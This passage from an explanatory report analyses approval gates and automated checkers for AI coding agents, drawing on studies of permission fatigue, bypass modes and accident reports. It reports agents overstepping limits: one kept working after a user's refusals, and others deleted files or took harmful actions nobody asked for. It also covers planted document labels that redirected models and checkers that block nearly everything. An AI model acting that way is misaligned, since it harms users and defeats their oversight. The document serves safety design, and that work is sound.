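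A separate check could stop the remaining unauthorised actions, but it could not make an agent carry out an authorised action that it holds back from. In two of the three types of scenario, an ordinary program could do the check by looking up the action in the list of permissions. In the third type, the check needs a record of which document prompted the action.

Siu and colleagues also planted false labels inside documents, and the models followed them in 25 of 300 runs. The software should therefore keep real labels separate from anything a document's author can write.

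### Making a mistaken approval more expensive

Instead of clarifying the tag, a designer could tell the checker that mistaken approvals are very harmful. Kudum, Corbett and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Policies Change Probabilities*, using AI models as code reviewers. Four reviewers estimated the chance that each of 720 proposed fixes would fail and decided whether to accept it. Half of the fixes had failed their tests.

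In one condition, the penalty for accepting a bad fix was ten times the penalty for rejecting a good one. Under the decision rule given earlier, a reviewer should then reject any fix with at least a 1 in 11 chance of failing (about 9%). Rejecting both fixes for every issue would have brought a penalty of 1 unit per issue, but the reviewers' decisions brought between 1.4 and 3.7 units.

The reviewers' estimates also changed with the consequences of a mistake, which have no bearing on whether a fix works. For the same fix and evidence, the reported chance of failure changed by an average of 14 to 17 percentage points. For three of the four reviewers, this was clearly more than the variation between repeated answers to the same question.

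Kudum and colleagues then separated the estimate from the decision. They took the estimates reviewers had given when both errors carried the same penalty, and had ordinary code apply the 9% limit. This reduced the losses to between 1.0 and 1.13 units, but the code accepted at most 2.25% of the fixes. A more careful version, which combined each reviewer's estimate with one from a second model, accepted none.

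An approval gate would probably be less strict in ordinary use, where harmful actions are much rarer than the bad fixes were here, at half of the total. But where harm is common and evidence is weak, a high penalty can make a gate block nearly everything. The experiment also supports asking the checker only how likely harm is and setting the limit in code.

On average, adding the second model's estimate to the reviewer's improved accuracy and reduced losses when both types of error were weighted equally. But for three of the four reviewers, the second model's estimate was more accurate alone than in combination, so it largely replaced those reviewers instead of complementing them.

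### Adding a model from another company

In November 2026, *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* tested whether different developers' models miss different things, using 15 openly available models. The researchers measured how often two models accepted the same false statement, and inferred each model's judgement from its internal activity.

With one method, pairs of models from different families had a lower error correlation than pairs from the same family (0.26 compared with 0.36), but the share of false statements that both models accepted was almost the same (8.9% compared with 9.8%). With another method, this share was slightly higher for mixed pairs. Correlation accounted for only about half of the shared errors, and the rest depended on how often each model was wrong by itself. A more accurate second model may therefore help more than a less similar one.

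An automated check cannot enforce a rule that nobody stated. If the user has not said that colleagues' files are off limits, two checkers that read the same request will both lack that fact, even if different companies built them. In Yang and colleagues' common procedure, even the most cautious of the ten model settings wrongly approved 29% of out-of-scope actions before the scope statements were added.

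### What confirmation adds to a vague tag and to an explicit one

Claude Code's results from the scope study show how much the earlier example depends on the tag. In that example, the tag wrongly covers 2 of 10 harmful actions and correctly covers about 9,790 benign ones.

| Tag | Wrongful executions prevented | Wrongful blocks added | Break-even, in wrongful blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague request | 0.7 | about 4,100 | about 6,200 |
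| Complete scope statement | 1.8 | about 200 | about 110 |

Both break-evens are too high for ordinary work, where Anthropic measured far fewer wrongful blocks. But with the same products and actions, a complete tag made confirmation nearly 60 times easier to justify.

The comparison leaves out how stating the scope affects the agent. If a clear scope also prevented nine in ten harmful proposals, the check would prevent only about 0.2 wrongful executions, and the break-even would rise to about 1,100. Stating the scope could therefore prevent more harm than checking each action against it. The check would still help against planted instructions and mistakes about which job or file a command affects.

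When the tag is vague, a second model can still catch actions that are dangerous under almost any reading of the request, such as sending passwords to a stranger. But it is poor at judging whether "old branches" includes a colleague's branches. A gate should hold any action with an incomplete tag, however confident the checker is, just as Griffin and colleagues' active macrophages did not engulf half-coated red cells.

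The user has to supply the missing part. For the branch deletion, the gate could ask whether the request covers the server and whether it covers other people's branches. The answer would confirm this action and give the agent and the checker a rule for later ones. Yang and colleagues did not measure how often a gate would need to ask. In the earlier study of permission rules, most people preferred to be asked every time, so many users may want to leave the scope open until a specific action forces them to decide.

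## Records from coding agents in daily use

When coding agents constantly ask for permission, users nearly always give it. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts, and by August it put the figure at 97%. It did not explain how it calculated either figure, so the rise may not reflect a change in behaviour.

Even careful users may have a high approval rate. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of all actions. Anthropic's experiment with planted dangerous commands is better evidence of inattention, because testers refused fewer of those commands later in a session.

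Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval before starting work, a much higher rate than for single commands. Part of the difference must be that a plan for a whole task gives people more to disagree with. But a plan may also be a better stage at which to ask for approval, because someone who reads "delete thirty branches from the server" can object before the agent proposes any command. An approved plan would also be a more precise authorisation tag than "clean up old branches", as long as the gate checked each later command against it.

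### What developers say about their own habits

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said they "stopped caring" after seeing similar requests again and again.

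About 77% of respondents said they still check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully than other requests, and 23% said they would never let an agent delete anything. These are self-reports, though, and Anthropic's testers approved most of the clearly dangerous commands they saw. Salerno and colleagues recruited respondents through professional contacts and online communities, which may have attracted people with strong opinions about permissions.

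Software that learns a user's preferences from past approvals is risky, because a long run of approvals may reflect fatigue or a deadline rather than consent. An approval gate should therefore not relax its checks after such a run.

Refusals can be ambiguous too. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking for approval but kept working. The interviewee couldn't tell whether its new approach complied with the refusals. A user who refuses a command to delete branches on the server may object only to that command or to any change on the server. A gate could prompt the user to specify which they mean and apply the answer to later actions.

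In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked whether people who are careful with code are also careful with actions. They surveyed developers in August and September 2026 and kept 203 of 583 submissions after removing incomplete, duplicate, rushed and suspicious ones. The survey covered seven types of action, such as reading secrets, running destructive commands and using the internet. Of these developers, 64% often approved at least one type without close review.

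The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An agent can delete a database without leaving a trace in the code it hands over, so careful code review is a poor substitute for checking actions.

In a survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review than those who didn't (70% compared with 43%). The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users might both hear about more problems and approve more actions. So warning people about the risks may not be enough to make them read the prompts. The sample was not random, and the survey can't show what causes what.

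### How reviewers change with experience

Code review records show changes in people's behaviour without relying on their memories. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten pull requests (sets of proposed code changes) from AI agents. The reviews covered seven months of 2025 and came from public projects on the code-hosting site GitHub.

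Yu and colleagues split each person's reviews into an earlier and a later period. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier period to 36.8% in the later one. They also sorted all the reviews into ten groups by the reviewer's experience at the time.

| | Least experienced tenth | Most experienced tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the code | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
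| Comments on the code, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words in those comments, per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

The number of comments fell by 22% and the number of words by about 28%, while the size of the pull requests hardly changed. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

Yu and colleagues consider habituation the most likely explanation. They argue that reviewers who had good reason to trust the agents more would approve more often but inspect the code just as closely. But comments reflect the problems reviewers find as well as the effort they make. If the agents' code improved, attentive reviewers would also approve more of it and comment less. The agents did receive updates during 2025, and the study did not measure code quality. Reviewers' median response time also rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but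 that includes the time a pull request spent waiting.

Even the most experienced group approved fewer than half of the pull requests at each review, far below the 97% approval rate for permission prompts. People seem more willing to object when they review finished work or a plan than when they answer a permission prompt.

### How users remove the gate

Many users respond to constant prompts by turning them off. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without a prompt, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. According to Anthropic, 5% allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed any command that starts a general-purpose program such as Python. The second rule is almost as broad as the first, because an agent can write a Python program that does nearly anything, including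 deleting files.

Other users skip the rules altogether. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks, and 62% of users had either used that mode or told Claude Code not to ask again about a shell command. The Decoder, citing another Anthropic analysis, reports that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions and that users grant more autonomy as they gain experience.

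OpenAI has seen the same habits among its own staff. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority allowed every command beginning with "python". One settings file always allowed a command that starts another copy of Codex with its protections switched off.

Each of these choices saves the user time immediately but adds a small chance of harm later. A user who has answered a hundred prompts without seeing anything dangerous has little reason to expect the next one to matter. Removing the approval step can therefore be sensible for one afternoon's work, even if it causes more harm across millions of sessions.

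The earlier example shows how easily this can cancel the benefit of a second signal. With 10 harmful actions among 10,000, an average of 2 run if the gate checks only the tag, and 0.2 run if it also requires a confirmation. If the confirmations lead users to bypass the gate in a quarter of sessions, and harmful actions are equally common in every session, then all 2.5 harmful actions in those sessions run, plus 0.15 in the others. The total is 2.65, which is more than the 2 that run when the gate checks only the tag.

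In this example, the stricter gate is worse once users bypass it in more than about 18% of sessions. This optimistically assumes that nobody would bypass a gate that checked only the tag. Still, a designer comparing two gates should count the users who switch each one off.

### Asking only at the boundary

Asking people for approval less often can help keep them from switching the gate off. Codex does this by requiring approval only for actions that go outside its sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with a snapshot of 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI.

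| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review | 9,280 |
| Crossed the boundary, and Auto-review approved | 713 |
| Auto-review denied, and Codex found a safer way | 4 |
| Auto-review denied, and Codex stopped to ask the user | 3 |

Requiring confirmation only for actions that cross the sandbox boundary reduces the number of confirmations from 10,000 to 720, or by 93%, even without an automated checker. At ten seconds each, a person would need two hours to answer them instead of about 28. Auto-review then handles the 720 requests, leaving three questions for the user.

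OpenAI presents the numbers as an illustration and notes that they depend on the work and on how users set up the sandbox. The snapshot shows how much reviewing time a boundary can save, but it does not show how many of the 713 approved actions were harmful, whether the seven denials were correct, or what went wrong among the 9,280 actions that nobody reviewed.

Some companies that use automated checkers add their own boundaries. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto who switches to approving each action by hand when working on production systems, the ones customers depend on. A manager at Garner Health set Claude Code's checker not to approve messages to other people. Both reserve human confirmation for actions that would be hard to undo.

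Anthropic published these accounts and chose the customers, so they show what is possible rather than typical. They include a Gusto analysis in which about 10% of sessions contained a denial, which Vorwerck treats as evidence that the checker is useful. But Anthropic had measured a wrongful-block rate of 0.4% per tool call. At that rate, a session of 26 harmless calls would have a 10% chance of at least one denial. Without knowing how many of the denials were correct, we can't tell whether the checker was preventing harm or making mistakes.

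### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic has also compared how often harm occurred with manual approval and with auto mode. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, and only from accounts that had agreed to let it use their data. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10. Overwriting a temporary file scored 0, deleting rows from a production database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10. The model also graded how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

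Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a harmful action at severity level 7 or above that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The share was higher with manual approval at every severity level Anthropic tested.

This does not show that auto mode caused the difference, because users chose the mode themselves. People may have preferred manual approval when working on production systems, as the Gusto engineer does and Anthropic recommends. Those sessions would have had more opportunities for serious harm in either mode. The bias could also run the other way, since auto mode sessions tend to be longer and give the agent more chances to do damage.

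Looking only at flagged sessions can also make two equally safe modes appear to differ in safety. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, of which 24 contained serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 381 manual sessions and 1,000 auto mode sessions, including all 24 harmful ones each time, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%. This could happen if the systems also flagged attempts that the checker had blocked. Anthropic did not publish the number of sessions, so nobody outside the company can rule this out or calculate the margin of error.

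It is also unclear how often users confirmed actions in the manual sessions. Many had written broad rules that apply in manual mode but not in auto mode, so some of the harmful actions in manual sessions may have run without a prompt. In that case, the comparison is partly between a checker and no check.

Random assignment would solve most of these problems. If Anthropic randomly chose which sessions used auto mode and counted harm in every session, differences between users and tasks would balance out on average. Serious harm is rare, so the trial would need very many sessions, but a company with millions of users could run one.

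### A second approval after an outage

A company that adds an approval step after an accident could compare its records from before and after the change. Amazon had an opportunity to do this after a December 2025 outage of AWS Cost Explorer, which shows cloud customers what they are spending. The outage reportedly lasted 13 hours, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* (2026).

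The *Financial Times* attributed the problem to Amazon's coding agent, Kiro. Amazon blamed a misconfigured role (a mistake in the access settings) and said any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It then introduced several safeguards, including "mandatory peer review for production access".

According to Amazon, the authorisation tag was wrong. Amazon told CRN that Kiro asks for authorisation before any action by default, but users can configure which actions it may take (*AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*). Peer review adds a second person, who might notice an access mistake that the first person had made or overlooked. However, The Stack pointed out that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers an agent's access.

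The interruption affected one service in one of Amazon's 39 geographic regions, and the company said it received no customer inquiries about it. Amazon did not say in its statement how long the reviews take or whether they have prevented anything, so the case shows only that a large company thought a second approval was worth adding.

A later case is harder to interpret. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that, after outages on Amazon's shopping site in March 2026, an internal note promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most important systems. Amazon denied reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools.

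### Damaged files and the option to undo

The largest collection of accidents comes from users' own reports. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gathered 290 public reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. Most came from GitHub, and the rest from social media, product forums, blogs and a government database of security flaws. Of the 290 reports, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness. The team labelled 100 reports by hand, had an AI agent label all 290, and then reviewed the agent's labels.

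Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 cases. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval prompt did not give enough information for a sound decision (some involved both). One person turned off deletion protection so an agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Of the reports that made clear whether the user could recover, 40% described permanent losses.

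These reports are useful for showing where damage happens. Only 42% of the cases with known scope involved harm outside the project folder, so a gate that only checks actions outside the folder would miss many accidents, including the loss of work the user had not yet saved in version history. We can't use the reports to estimate how risky it is to switch approvals off, because nobody knows how many sessions ran unchecked without an accident, and people are more likely to post about a dramatic loss than a small one.

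YoloFS, a system proposed by Zhong and colleagues, keeps every change an agent makes to files separate from the user's real files until the user agrees to it. The user sees which files the agent changed and can accept or discard the changes together. The agent can also inspect what each command did and undo it. Reading a password can't be undone, so YoloFS asks the user before the agent opens sensitive files.

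In tests of YoloFS, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. In the other three, the changes stayed separate, so the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time both with and without YoloFS, but needed less input from users with it. YoloFS has not yet been tested as closely in daily use.

YoloFS resembles a macrophage that holds a coated red cell without ingesting it, because the user's files stay intact until the user accepts the changes. The agent can keep working while the gate waits for the second signal, the user's approval, and the user can check what happened to the files instead of predicting it from a command. But this protects only files on the user's own machine. Deleting branches on a shared server, sending a message or making a payment has effects beyond that machine as soon as the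 action runs, so the user has to approve it beforehand.
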